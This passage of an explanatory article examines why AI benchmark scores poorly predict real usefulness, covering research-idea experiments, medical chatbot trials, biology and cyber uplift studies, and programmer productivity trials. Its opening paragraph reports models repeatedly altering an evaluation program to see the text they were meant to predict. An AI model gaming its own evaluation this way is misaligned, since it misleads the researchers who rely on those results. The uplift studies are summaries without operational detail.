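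Measured results can also mislead. During early development, models repeatedly altered the program in ways that let it see the text it was supposed to predict, and the researchers had to block this. When Si and colleagues used the results as a training reward for another model, its average idea improved but its best ideas did not. The model had learned to favor safe ideas, and on the second task, 119 of its final 128 were versions of the same two simple changes, up from 51 at the start. The average was the wrong thing to reward because researchers usually care more about one excellent idea than about a good average.

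Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic gave newer models more freedom in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, asking AI agents to find ways of training a strong model with only a weaker model as its teacher. They measured the gap between the weak teacher and the strong model's full ability, and scored each method by the share of that gap the training recovered. According to Anthropic, two human researchers recovered 23% in seven days, and the agents closed almost all of the remaining gap in five more. The Decoder, a news site, reports that nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 did this work and that the gains vanished in production. A small experiment provides much better evidence than a reviewer's guess, but its result may still be a poor proxy for what happens in real use.

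### Are newer models' ideas better?

These experiments show that newer models can find methods that work when they can test their ideas and learn from the results. Claude 3.5 Sonnet couldn't do this in the earlier studies, so its poor results are an unreliable guide to what current systems can do. But the new experiments don't show that untested ideas have become better, or that reviewers can now recognise the good ones. None repeats the 2025 comparison, in which people carried out human and model ideas under the same conditions.

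Other recent studies rely on judgements again. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) describes The AI Scientist, a system that thinks of ideas, runs the experiments and writes the papers. Its papers score higher with newer models, but the scores come from an automated reviewer. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compares proposals from six models with human papers and finds the models 11 points behind in overall rating. On execution, the gap was 8 points for proposals that matched an idea in a human paper and 15 points for the more unusual proposals that had no match.

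Newer models also often propose the same kind of idea. Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, gave nine models the earlier work behind 11,683 published papers and asked for a new idea each time. Between 47% and 64% of the models' ideas were attempts to connect separate lines of research, compared with 12% of the ideas in the papers. Such an idea may be good, and a reviewer who sees only one would have no reason to mark it down, because the repetition is visible only across many ideas.

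## Why a model's correct answer may not reach the user

The researchers who carried out a model's ideas knew enough to fix a faulty proposal. People who consult a chatbot usually know much less about their problem, so a model that can answer their question correctly may still fail to help them.

The user first has to describe the problem, and may leave out the detail that matters most. The model answers the question it receives, which may not be the one the user meant to ask. The user then has to understand the answer and decide whether to trust, question or ignore it. Finally, the user acts and can still make mistakes, as some Planorama participants did with correct plans. Most benchmarks supply a complete description of the problem and cover only the model's answer.

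### From accuracy to success

A simple formula links a model's accuracy to what its users achieve:

user success = P(model right) × P(user adopts it) + P(model wrong) × P(user corrects it)

Here "adopts" covers every step from the model's correct answer to a correct result, including understanding the answer and carrying it out properly. "Corrects" means that the user gets a correct result even though the model was wrong, whether by spotting the mistake, asking again or ignoring the model.

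Suppose model A is usually right but writes long technical answers, while model B makes more mistakes but explains itself plainly. These numbers are invented:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Model right | 90% | 70% |
| Users adopt a right answer | 75% | 90% |
| Users correct a wrong answer | 20% | 30% |
| User success | 0.90 × 0.75 + 0.10 × 0.20 = 69.5% | 0.70 × 0.90 + 0.30 × 0.30 = 72% |

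B's users do slightly better, although B makes three times as many mistakes as A. Under the formula, A's developer would improve user success more by raising adoption than by raising accuracy. An increase in adoption from 75% to 85% would add 9 points, while an increase in accuracy from 90% to 95% would add less than 3.

In *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (2020), Bansal and colleagues argued that predictable behaviour may be worth a slight loss of accuracy when a person either accepts a system's recommendation or solves the task alone. This is because a person who knows when the system tends to fail also knows when to take over. They trained prediction models to maximise the expected result of the whole team, taking account of human skill and the consequences of mistakes, and that result improved. The models were not chatbots, so the experiments support the principle but don't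 show how much it matters for language models.

The rates in the formula affect each other, since a user who trusts the model more will adopt more of its right answers but correct fewer of its wrong ones. The formula also uses the model's accuracy on what users actually type, which can be very different from its benchmark score.

### Exam questions turned into conversations

HALIE, a framework for testing models with users (Lee and colleagues, 2022), was the forerunner of the experiments that measure this difference. It covered five kinds of task, including question answering, which used 30 questions from the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) also tested models with users, on 396 MMLU questions about mathematics, physics and moral judgement.

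One paper compares model-alone accuracy, which is how often the model answers correctly when given the whole question, with user-with-model accuracy, which is how often a person answers correctly after working with the model. Each participant answered three questions alone and then nine with a chatbot, either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8b. For those nine, some participants could use the chatbot immediately, while others first had to try each question themselves. Everyone had to send the chatbot at least one serious message, but nobody told them how to use it. Participants earned ten cents for each correct answer. The main study had 650 participants, and with two pilot studies the dataset contains 7,336 conversations.

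To get the model-alone scores, the researchers ran each model 50 times on every question. In the usual benchmark format, the model is given five worked examples and may reply only with the letter of an option. In a second format, it is given the question and options without further instructions and answers freely, and GPT-4o then identifies which option the model chose.

| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
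| Average gap between letter-only accuracy and user-with-model accuracy | 21 points |
| Average gap between free-text accuracy and user-with-model accuracy | 10 points |
| Correlation between free-text and user-with-model accuracy, question by question | about 0.45 |
| GPT-4o's lead over Llama when each model works alone, free text | 25 points |
| GPT-4o's lead when people go straight to the chatbot | 9 points |
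| GPT-4o's lead when people first try the question themselves | 5 points |

About half of the benchmark's error therefore came from its answer format, before any user was involved. GPT-4o scores 48% on high-school mathematics on one public leaderboard that uses the letter-only format, but it did quite well when it could answer freely. Letting a model answer as it would answer a customer takes almost no extra effort, so evaluators who want to predict usefulness have little reason not to.

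The correlation between a model's accuracy alone and the accuracy of people using it is harder to improve. It was 0.45, so users may still get a question wrong even if the model usually answers it correctly alone. Chang and colleagues calculated that if people with a model were exactly as accurate as the model alone, the correlation would be between 0.88 and 0.94, rather than 1, because each question had a limited number of user answers. Model-alone accuracy had an even weaker correlation, about 0.27, with how much the chatbot improved on people's own efforts. Combining the model's score with the score of people working alone raised the correlation with user-with-model accuracy only to between 0.55 and 0.63.

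The formula explains why the lead shrank. If users treat two models alike, then:

gap with users = gap alone × (P(user adopts) − P(user corrects))

If users adopt 80% of a model's correct answers and correct 50% of its wrong ones, for instance, a 25-point gap between two models becomes a 7.5-point gap between their users. A high correction rate is plausible here because many people can do elementary mathematics without help, and those who had already worked out an answer were best placed to notice a wrong one. This could change a buyer's decision, because a small model that runs on a phone looks inadequate when it is 25 points behind but might be good enough at 5.

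### What happened in the conversations

Chang and colleagues had GPT-4o label the conversations to find out how they differed from the benchmark. They counted only 34% as mirroring the benchmark, meaning that the user's first real message closely reworded the question, the model gave an answer and the user submitted that answer.

In more than 300 conversations with GPT-4o and 116 with Llama, the user gave a wrong answer to a question that the same model had answered correctly in all 50 runs.

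| What the model told the user | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8b |
|---|---|---|
| The right answer | 36% | 23% |
| A wrong answer | 21% | 43% |
| No clear answer | 43% | 34% |

In most of these failures the user never saw the right answer, so distrust cannot have been the main problem. Many users had asked a related but different question, often leaving out information needed to solve a mathematical problem. In 69% of the GPT-4o failures, the first message was not a close rewording of the original question. Rewording probably caused much of the loss, although people who understand a question poorly may also be the ones who reword it badly. The 36% in the first row are a separate problem, because those users saw the right answer and chose another.

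Some users also reached the right answer on questions that a model almost always got wrong by itself. In nearly half of these cases, the model gave them the answer, and their wording had apparently helped. In about a tenth, the model began with a wrong or unclear answer and reached the right one later in the conversation. Some of the rest were lucky guesses, since a guess among four options is right a quarter of the time.

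The chatbots helped overall. People who had first tried a question alone corrected 54% of their wrong answers after using the chatbot, and changed only 10% of their right answers to wrong ones. At those rates, someone who gets half the questions right alone would get 72% right with help. No group got a second try without the chatbot, so some of the gain may come from trying again.

The participants also had the full text of each question on the screen and could have copied it. People with a real problem may care more about the answer than a participant earning ten cents, but they have no such text and have to decide for themselves what to include when they describe the problem.

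### Medical advice for the public

Symptoms are a good test of that decision because patients often don't know which ones matter. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, ran a randomised trial with 1,298 adults in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who develops a sudden severe headache at the cinema, and agreed on the best response to each, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

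Participants imagined themselves in a scenario, chose a course of action and named the conditions they had considered. Three groups each used a different chatbot, based on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, which searches the internet before answering. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or their own knowledge. Each group produced 600 responses.

| Share that included a relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
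|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, given the whole scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model, at any point in a conversation with a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| User's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

On average, the rate of correct answers fell by about 26 points between the complete scenario and the conversation, and by at least another 34 between the conversation and the user's final answer. Users adopted a relevant suggestion in at most about half of the conversations that contained one, even assuming that every correct final answer came from the chatbot.

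Users of all three chatbots were less likely than the control group to name a relevant condition. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13). That puts the control group's rate at no more than about 48%, which is low, but the chatbots made users even worse at this part of the task.

The models were less accurate at choosing what to do. On their own, they picked the best course of action only 56.3% of the time, so they had fewer correct answers to give users. Participants who used the models picked it less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as the control group. People in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the situation was.

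Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out important information, and only seven of those users supplied more later. Some people asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited how useful the model's reply could be. The models also made mistakes. Two users described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one received advice to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

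The chatbots also made it hard to choose among their suggestions. They mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34.0% were relevant. Of the conditions users listed in their final answers, 38.7% were relevant, so users were barely better than chance at picking the good suggestions. It would be unfair to blame them for ignoring correct advice, since it was mixed with so much wrong advice and laypeople had no obvious way to tell the two apart.

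An ordinary medical benchmark did not predict this. The researchers took 236 relevant questions from MedQA, a collection of medical exam questions, and found that the models' scores were largely unrelated to the users' results on matching scenarios. In several cases a model scored over 80% on the exam questions while fewer than 20% of its users succeeded. Conversations with simulated patients predicted users' results little better.

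The participants were not ill, and fear might make a real patient more thorough or more confused. The scenarios also involved common conditions, which favoured the control group because people may recognise them or find them easily with a search engine. A chatbot might be more useful to someone with a rare disease.

### When the description is already complete

An earlier trial tested what happens after a model has answered. Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, gave 600 people in Germany a description written by a real patient. The participants judged how urgently the patient needed care, read advice from either ChatGPT or a symptom-checking app called Ada, and judged again. The researchers had entered the symptoms themselves, so the participants skipped the first step, describing the problem.

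People who read Ada's advice improved from 53.2% correct to 64.5%, while those who read ChatGPT's barely changed, going from 54.8% to 54.2%. ChatGPT had received the whole text, so poor descriptions can't explain this. One reason is that 83% of its readers kept their first judgement. Another is that those who changed mostly moved towards more urgent care, and the share of home-treatable cases they recognised fell from 16.3% to 8.1%. Among Ada's readers, that share rose from 13.1% to 36.9%. In interviews, some people complained that ChatGPT's advice was generic and didn't indicate how likely each explanation was, whereas Ada stated how many people in a hundred with such symptoms had each condition.

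The paper's rates for how often people adopted and corrected ChatGPT's advice are unreliable. It reports that 38 of 52 people with a wrong first answer switched after correct advice, but gives this as 57% instead of 73%. It also reports that 14 of 36 people with a right first answer abandoned it after wrong advice. Together, these counts would leave 24 more people with the right answer than before, yet accuracy did not rise.

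### Newer medical studies

Both trials used 2024 models. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but don't know whether people using them will also do better. No repeat of the Oxford trial with current models appears to have been published.

A better model could help by asking for what the user has left out, as doctors do when they take a patient's history. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients. In 66 of them, the diagnosis that doctors reached from the referral letter and the history agreed with the one they finally accepted. The paper calls the difference between what a patient says and a ready-made test case the "preformulation gap", and argues that evaluations should check whether a model asks the key questions first.

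In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), Google compared two versions of a chatbot that leads people through set steps before a medical appointment with a chatbot that had minimal instructions. The study was offered to 5,960 US adults. Clinicians rated the structured conversations as more comprehensive and better suited to each patient's health, and participants who had them more often said they felt prepared and confident about what to ask. The structure may well have helped, but clinicians' ratings and reports that participants gave immediately after the conversation don't establish whether anything went better at the appointment.

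Tests of the model alone can also make it look worse than it is. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.2, on 17 medical scenarios, presented both with exam-style rules and as ordinary patient messages. The exam format contributed to the models' apparent failures to judge urgency. In ChatBench, too, a restrictive format accounted for part of the gap between the benchmark and real use.

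Outside medicine, current models have trouble guiding a simulated person through a physical task. In Wang, Wen and colleagues' *InteractiveWorld* (2026), the best of 12 models, Claude Fable 5.1, led the person to success in 41.7% of household tasks, while ideal guidance led to success in all of them.

### Beginners in the laboratory

The gap between written tests and practical results is particularly wide in biology. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026). Researchers and governments worried that such models could give beginners dangerous skills.

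In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested how well beginners could use models to solve difficult biology problems on a computer. The beginners worked on eight sets of problems, spending up to 13 hours on the longest tasks. Those with access to several models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The researchers had expert results for four of the sets, and the beginners with models beat the experts on three of them. The models alone often did better than the beginners using them, so the beginners were not getting everything the models could offer.

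The study was small. Ten people without a science background did the written problems, alternating in a fixed order between working with and without models. Another 47 people with programming experience did the longer computing tasks, and the study randomly assigned conditions only in this group. Even so, the improvement on written problems is large enough to take seriously.

The laboratory trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* had a stronger design. Active Site, a non-profit, randomly assigned 153 beginners to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading models. Without human guidance, they had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks that represent part of the work of producing a virus. The assessors didn't know who had used a model.

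Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). With so few successes, the true effect could be anything from a large reduction in the success rate to more than a doubling. After the trial, the researchers pooled the evidence from all the tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. These results make a very large benefit from mid-2025 models unlikely, but a modest one is still possible.

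Most specialists had expected models to help more. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues collected predictions from 77 people before the results were known. The median prediction was that 27% of the group with models would succeed. Virology experts predicted 40%, and superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, predicted 16%. Forecasters also overestimated the success rate of the group without models, predicting 12%, so they had partly misjudged how hard the work was. But they also expected models to more than double the success rate, which did not happen.

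One explanation is that laboratory work depends on manual skill and experience that text cannot convey. The loss would then occur at the last step, when the user acts. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reexamined the participants' conversations and found that the models had often given incorrect advice, which was a second cause. The benchmarks had overestimated how often the models would be right about the questions that came up in this work.

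Newer models can make fewer errors in their advice, though they can do little about a user's poor manual skill. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models answer more accurately, so the 2025 result is a poor basis for reassurance about current systems. However, their analysis checks only the advice, which a beginner would still have to follow.

When a task can be done entirely on a computer, an AI agent can do it itself, so the user doesn't have to understand and apply the model's answer. RAND, a research organisation, had found no statistically significant benefit when people used AI for cyberattack exercises. It then tested agents, and Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues concluded in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (2026) that the agents of April 2026 make cyberattack abilities much more widely available, even to people without expertise. A trial of people using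 chatbots can therefore underestimate what the same people could achieve by giving the whole task to an agent.

### When people and models do better together

Human–AI synergy means that a person and a model together do better than either would alone. This is a stricter standard than usefulness, because the pair also has to beat the model alone. By the formula, users improve on the model's own accuracy when the mistakes they correct outnumber the right answers they lose:

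P(model wrong) × P(user corrects) > P(model right) × (1 − P(user adopts))

In the invented example, model B's users reach 72% accuracy, while the model alone reaches 70%. They gain 0.30 × 0.30 = 9 points by correcting mistakes and lose 0.70 × 0.10 = 7 points by rejecting or misusing right answers. This is synergy if they would score below 72% without the model. Model A's users gain 2 points and lose 22.5. To match A's own accuracy, they would have to adopt almost 98% of its right answers. Synergy becomes harder to achieve as models improve, because users have fewer mistakes to correct and more right answers to lose.

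ChatBench fits this pattern. People using the weaker model, Llama, were more accurate than Llama alone on 44% of questions and less accurate on 39%. People using GPT-4o were more accurate than the model alone on only 15% of questions and less accurate on 57%. Some questions had as few as five user answers, so many of the differences on individual questions are due to chance, but the contrast between the models is large. The best examples of a real contribution from both user and model are the questions on which a user's wording led the model to an answer it almost never found alone.

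Users with some training may miss fewer of a model's correct answers. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 68 medical students diagnosed patients from case descriptions, and a random half could use a model. Those with the model gave the correct main diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for the others. For one rare disease of the blood vessels, the figures were 85.3% and zero. The students could recognise a plausible diagnosis even when they wouldn't have thought of it, which the members of the public in the Oxford trial apparently could not. The model was very useful to these students, but synergy also requires students with the model to do better than the model alone.

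Users could also match a highly accurate model by accepting all its answers, but then nobody would catch its mistakes. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) tested this with 46 physicians who assess skin conditions and who each made 16 pairs of decisions. The invitation did not mention that the model's answer or citations would sometimes be wrong. The model improved the physicians' accuracy overall but led some of them to rely on it when it was wrong. They were much better qualified than an ordinary patient to notice the errors.

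## Programmers: benchmark scores, preferences, perceived speed and measured speed

A programmer can run a model's code to see whether it works, which a patient cannot do with a diagnosis. Programmers should therefore catch more of a model's mistakes than members of the public did in the medical trials. Their work also leaves detailed records, so researchers can compare which suggestions programmers accept, how much faster they think they are, and how long they actually take.

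### Three measures in one trial

*The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared benchmark scores, preferences and speed in one randomised trial with 243 people, most of them computer science students. Each person had 35 minutes to solve as many short programming tasks as possible. A control group worked without a model. Three groups had autocomplete, which suggests the next piece of code and inserts it if the programmer presses the tab key. Four groups had a chat window and could copy code from the model's replies.

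The 17 tasks included algorithm puzzles, rearranging tables of data, and changing or extending existing code. The models didn't see the task descriptions, so programmers had to explain what they wanted. The benchmark was HumanEval, a set of 164 short hand-written problems with software tests.

Without a model, people took 400 seconds per task on average. Three models appeared in both forms, autocomplete and chat:

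| Model, from lowest to highest benchmark score | Change in time per task | Autocomplete suggestions accepted | Chat replies copied | Helpfulness rating out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7b | +10 seconds | 9% | 29% | 4.2 |
| CodeLlama-34b | −64 seconds | 5% | 27% | 3.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | −78 seconds | 15% | 35% | 5.1 |

Only GPT-3.5's time saving was statistically significant, and no group completed significantly more tasks than the control group. GPT-4o, which the researchers added later without random assignment, saved 60 seconds.

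Programmers mostly worked faster with models that had higher benchmark scores, but the gains in speed were not proportional to the gains in score. In the chat groups, CodeLlama-34b scored 19% higher than CodeLlama-7b in relative terms, and its users finished tasks 22.8% faster (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 38.7). GPT-3.5 scored 85% higher than CodeLlama-34b, but its users were only 8.3% faster (−11.2 to 24.6).

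Mozannar and colleagues suggest that after a certain point, further gains on benchmarks may bring no practical benefit. Their results are consistent with this but don't establish it. The two intervals overlap for most of their length, so the second step may have helped as much as the first. The time saved also could not have stayed proportional to benchmark gains, because at the rate of the first step, an 85% gain would cut the time by 102%.

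Some levelling off is likely in any case, because a model can shorten only part of the job. Suppose a programmer spends 200 of the 400 seconds writing code and the other 200 understanding the task and testing the result. A model that wrote perfect code instantly would save less than half the time, because the programmer would still have to explain the task to it.

The effect on speed also seemed to depend on the kind of task. People with a model were 26.3% faster at rearranging data and 17.1% faster at changing existing code, but 11.4% slower at algorithm puzzles. The puzzles came from the HumanEval benchmark, so the models helped least with the kind of problem that the benchmark tests.

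### Acceptance rates as a proxy

The acceptance rate is an attractive proxy measure because companies can count accepted suggestions automatically, without questioning or timing anyone. According to *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026), surveys generally find that programmers who accept more suggestions report feeling more productive and satisfied. *Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise* (2026) cites an earlier study in which the acceptance rate predicted perceived productivity better than other measures did.

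In Mozannar and colleagues' study, acceptance rates put the three models in the same order as the helpfulness ratings. CodeLlama-34b came last, although its users were nearly as fast as those with GPT-3.5. Participants' comments suggest they disliked it because its autocomplete suggestions often ignored the surrounding code or used the wrong programming language. Its chat replies took about ten seconds, twice as long as the other models', but the delay had no significant effect on participants' performance.

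The researchers conclude that preferences do not correlate with performance, a strong claim to make from three models. GPT-3.5 came first on every measure, so the rankings by preference and performance differ only in the order of the two CodeLlama models. The difference between those two models' acceptance rates could be due to chance.

The acceptance rate can mislead because it depends on when suggestions appear. People were 3 to 10 times more likely to accept a suggestion if they had asked for it. Suppose an assistant shows 100 suggestions and the programmer accepts 10. If a new version shows only the 20 that the programmer requests, and the programmer accepts 8, the acceptance rate rises from 10% to 40% even though the programmer gets less code from the model. A company could easily mistake this change for an improvement.

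Programmers often accept a suggestion just to see it with syntax highlighting, then delete it, so acceptance also doesn't mean that the code was good. Mozannar and colleagues therefore checked whether accepted code was still there after 15, 30 and 60 seconds. Suggestions from GPT-3.5 and CodeLlama-34b survived more often than those from CodeLlama-7b, which matches the speed results. Survival is as easy to record as acceptance, so it looks like the better proxy, though the evidence again comes from only three models. The check also required an exact match, so it counted a suggestion as lost even if the programmer had changed only one letter.

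### Code that fails its tests but saves effort

The maintainers in METR's study would have rejected about half of the code that passed SWE-bench's tests, so a benchmark can overstate how useful code is. A benchmark can also understate its usefulness. In *Aligning Offline Metrics and Human Judgments of Value for Code Generation Models* (Dibia, Fourney and colleagues, 2023), 49 professional programmers looked at HumanEval problems, each with a correct solution and a model's attempt. They rated how useful the attempt would be as a starting point and how much effort it would take to fix.

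Of 213 attempts that failed the tests, the programmers rated 90 (42%) as at least somewhat useful. One was a function for counting even and odd numbers, which needed only a short addition to work. A benchmark gives it zero, the same as an attempt that is entirely wrong. Passing was a much more reliable sign, since the programmers rated only 2 of the 77 passing attempts below "somewhat useful".

Dibia and colleagues proposed giving partial credit:

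combined score = min(1, pass + edit similarity)

Here "pass" is 1 if the code passes every test and 0 if it doesn't. Edit similarity measures, from 0 to 1, how few single-character changes would turn the code into the correct solution. The counting function has an edit similarity of 0.93, so its combined score is 0.93. The combined score correlated with programmers' ratings of usefulness at 0.70, compared with 0.62 for passing alone and 0.48 for edit similarity alone.

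The 42% is probably higher than it would be for ordinary problems, because the researchers over-sampled those on which the tests and edit similarity disagreed. The participants gave separate ratings with the correct solution on the screen and did not repair any code, whereas a programmer with a real task would first have to find the mistake. The ratings of usefulness and effort had a correlation of 0.94, but this may overstate the link, because the same people gave both, one straight after the other.

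*Beyond Pass@k* scores code for readability, style and ease of review, and also measures how long people took to review it. Across six models, this score had a correlation of 0.92 with the share of problems solved, although with so few models the true figure could be anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.99. Code written to do well on the score took 28% less time to review, and reviewers found more of its defects, benefits that the tests alone would not have shown.

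### METR's 2025 trial

Short tasks in an unfamiliar editor differ greatly from a programmer's ordinary work. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) instead had 16 programmers work on large, established open-source projects that they had contributed to for five years on average. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. METR paid the programmers $150 an hour.

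Each participant listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix or features to add, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether AI was allowed for each task. When it was allowed, participants could use any AI tool or none, and most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in model, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They recorded the time they spent on each task, including time spent on changes after another programmer had reviewed the code.

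Fixing the tasks before the coin toss solved a problem with earlier field experiments, which had counted lines of code or submitted changes. AI can raise those counts by making code longer or splitting one change into several. In METR's trial, the outcome was how much longer or shorter a task took:

change in time = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

The 246 tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The programmers had expected the opposite, and still believed it afterwards:

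| Source of the estimate | Change in time with AI | Time for a task that takes 100 minutes without AI |
|---|---|---|
| 34 economics experts, in advance | −39% | 61 minutes |
| 54 machine learning experts, in advance | −38% | 62 minutes |
| The programmers, in advance | −24% | 76 minutes |
| The programmers, after the study | −20% | 80 minutes |
| Measured result | +19% | 119 minutes |

The participants' predictions of how long individual tasks would take had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, both with and without AI. They could tell a long task from a short one, but they could not tell how much difference AI made, perhaps because they never did the same task both ways.

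Screen recordings show that when AI was allowed, participants spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information. They spent more of it writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking them, and were idle slightly more. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's outputs, and most said they had to make major changes to its code.

### Objections to the slowdown

The trial's most obvious weakness is its small size. The confidence interval for the slowdown runs from +2% to +39%, according to METR (2026), so the slowdown may have been very small. The raw averages differed by 34%, but the tasks with AI were slightly harder by the participants' own predictions, and the 19% estimate is adjusted for this.

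Inexperience with the tools may also have contributed to the slowdown, since only 44% of participants had used Cursor before. But those who had were slowed down by a similar amount, and there was no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. Some participants said they had used AI more than usual because of the experiment, and their slowdown was similar too. Becker and colleagues warn that these subgroups are too small for firm conclusions, so the checks weaken the objections without ruling them out.

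Programmers care about more than time. Some participants found working with AI less tiring, and many kept using Cursor. With AI, they also wrote 47% more lines of code for each hour they had expected a task to take, so they may have done more thorough work, although the quality seemed similar. If so, AI may have been more useful than the 19% slowdown suggests. But this doesn't explain why their estimates were wrong, because they had been asked about time.

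Participants also recorded their own times, which could be inaccurate. But people who thought AI was making them faster had little reason to exaggerate how long they took with it, and other ways of measuring the outcome gave similar results.

The setting is the strongest reason not to generalise from the slowdown. The participants knew their projects very well, so they had less to gain from help, and the models lacked much of the unwritten knowledge that the projects required. The slowdown was greater on tasks that participants knew better. Becker and colleagues say their results are consistent with large speedups on new projects or unfamiliar code.

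The evidence that participants misjudged AI's effect on their speed is stronger than the evidence that AI slowed them down. They estimated that AI reduced the time by 20%, but even at the most favourable end of the confidence interval it increased the time by 2%, a difference of 22 percentage points.

People can also underestimate how much AI speeds them up. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) contrasts METR's result with an earlier trial of GitHub Copilot, in which people wrote a simple web server. Those with Copilot finished 56% faster but estimated their gain at about 35%. A company therefore can't correct its programmers' estimates by subtracting a standard amount, because the estimates may be too high for one kind of work and too low for another.

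### Why METR could not repeat the trial

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. It included 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones, who worked on a wider range of projects, some of them smaller and newer. A minus sign again means that tasks took less time with AI:

| Trial and group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 programmers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
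| Late 2025, 10 returning programmers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, 47 new programmers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both newer intervals include zero, but some people quoted the −18% as proof of an 18% productivity boost. *METR's developer productivity research* (2026) corrects this misreading. METR calls the results unreliable and thinks the true savings were probably larger.

The main problem was that programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part because they would have had to do half of their tasks without it. Among those who did, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting work that AI could finish in 2 hours but would take 20 hours by hand. Pay had also fallen to $50 an hour, which made it easier to decline.

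A trial can underestimate how much time AI saves if programmers leave out the tasks where it helps most. Suppose AI saves a programmer 10% of the time on half of their tasks and 60% on the other half, and all the tasks take equally long without AI. The average saving is 35%. If the programmer submits only the first half, the trial will find a saving of 10%, however carefully the researchers assign and time the tasks.

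Two other problems arose after the tasks were assigned. Some participants were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Others ran AI agents and worked on something else while they waited, so they found it hard to say how long each task had taken. A programmer who supervises three agents on separate tasks for an hour might reasonably report either one hour or 20 minutes for each task.

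In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, TFD (2026) reanalysed the public data and found a time saving of 6% across all participants, with 12% on tasks where programmers had expected AI to save at least an hour and 5% on the rest. If that difference is real, programmers have some idea where AI will help most, and the tasks they held back probably included some where it would have helped most. But TFD gives no confidence intervals and chose the one-hour cut-off partly because it produced a larger difference.

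TFD also made a rough allowance for the missing tasks and programmers, which raised the estimated time saving to 20%. The allowance assumes that half of all tasks and programmers were missing and that these resembled the most favourable cases in the data. The missing cases could be even more favourable, like the 20-hour task that AI could finish in two hours, so 20% is not an upper limit.

The slowdown METR measured in 2025 is a poor guide to today's tools. METR thought programmers were probably getting more benefit by early 2026, and the models have improved a great deal since then. The trial is still important because it measured how wrong programmers can be about their own speed. Even with a better model, they can't see how long the same task would have taken without it. The size of this error with current tools is unknown.

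### What programmers have reported since

METR returned to self-reports with more careful questions between February and April 2026, when it surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and managers. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When asked how much more valuable their work had become, respondents gave median answers of 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording.

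AI can increase speed more than it increases value, because it changes which tasks people choose to do. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive data display in an hour instead of a week, but without AI the researcher might not have thought the display worth building. METR calls this task substitution.

METR gives several reasons to doubt that the gains are as large as reported. Only about 2% of the people it emailed replied, and people who like AI may have been more likely to reply. Seven respondents said on at least two questions that AI had made their work at least ten times as valuable. METR could examine the public work of two of them and concluded that both were exaggerating. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, possibly because they knew about the 2025 trial. If so, self-reports depend partly on what people have read about AI.

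Looking back a year, respondents also estimated that AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, during METR's first trial. They were different people from the trial's participants and had different jobs, so their estimate doesn't contradict the trial's result, but it relies on memory and can't be checked.

Surveys also disagree about whether the reported benefits are growing. InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026) describes a survey by Atlassian, a software company. The share of programmers who said AI saved them ten or more hours a week fell from 68% to 26% in a year, while the tools were improving. METR's respondents, however, thought their gains had risen over a similar period. Perhaps programmers now compare AI with last year's AI rather than with working without AI. The two surveys also differed in their questions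 and respondents.

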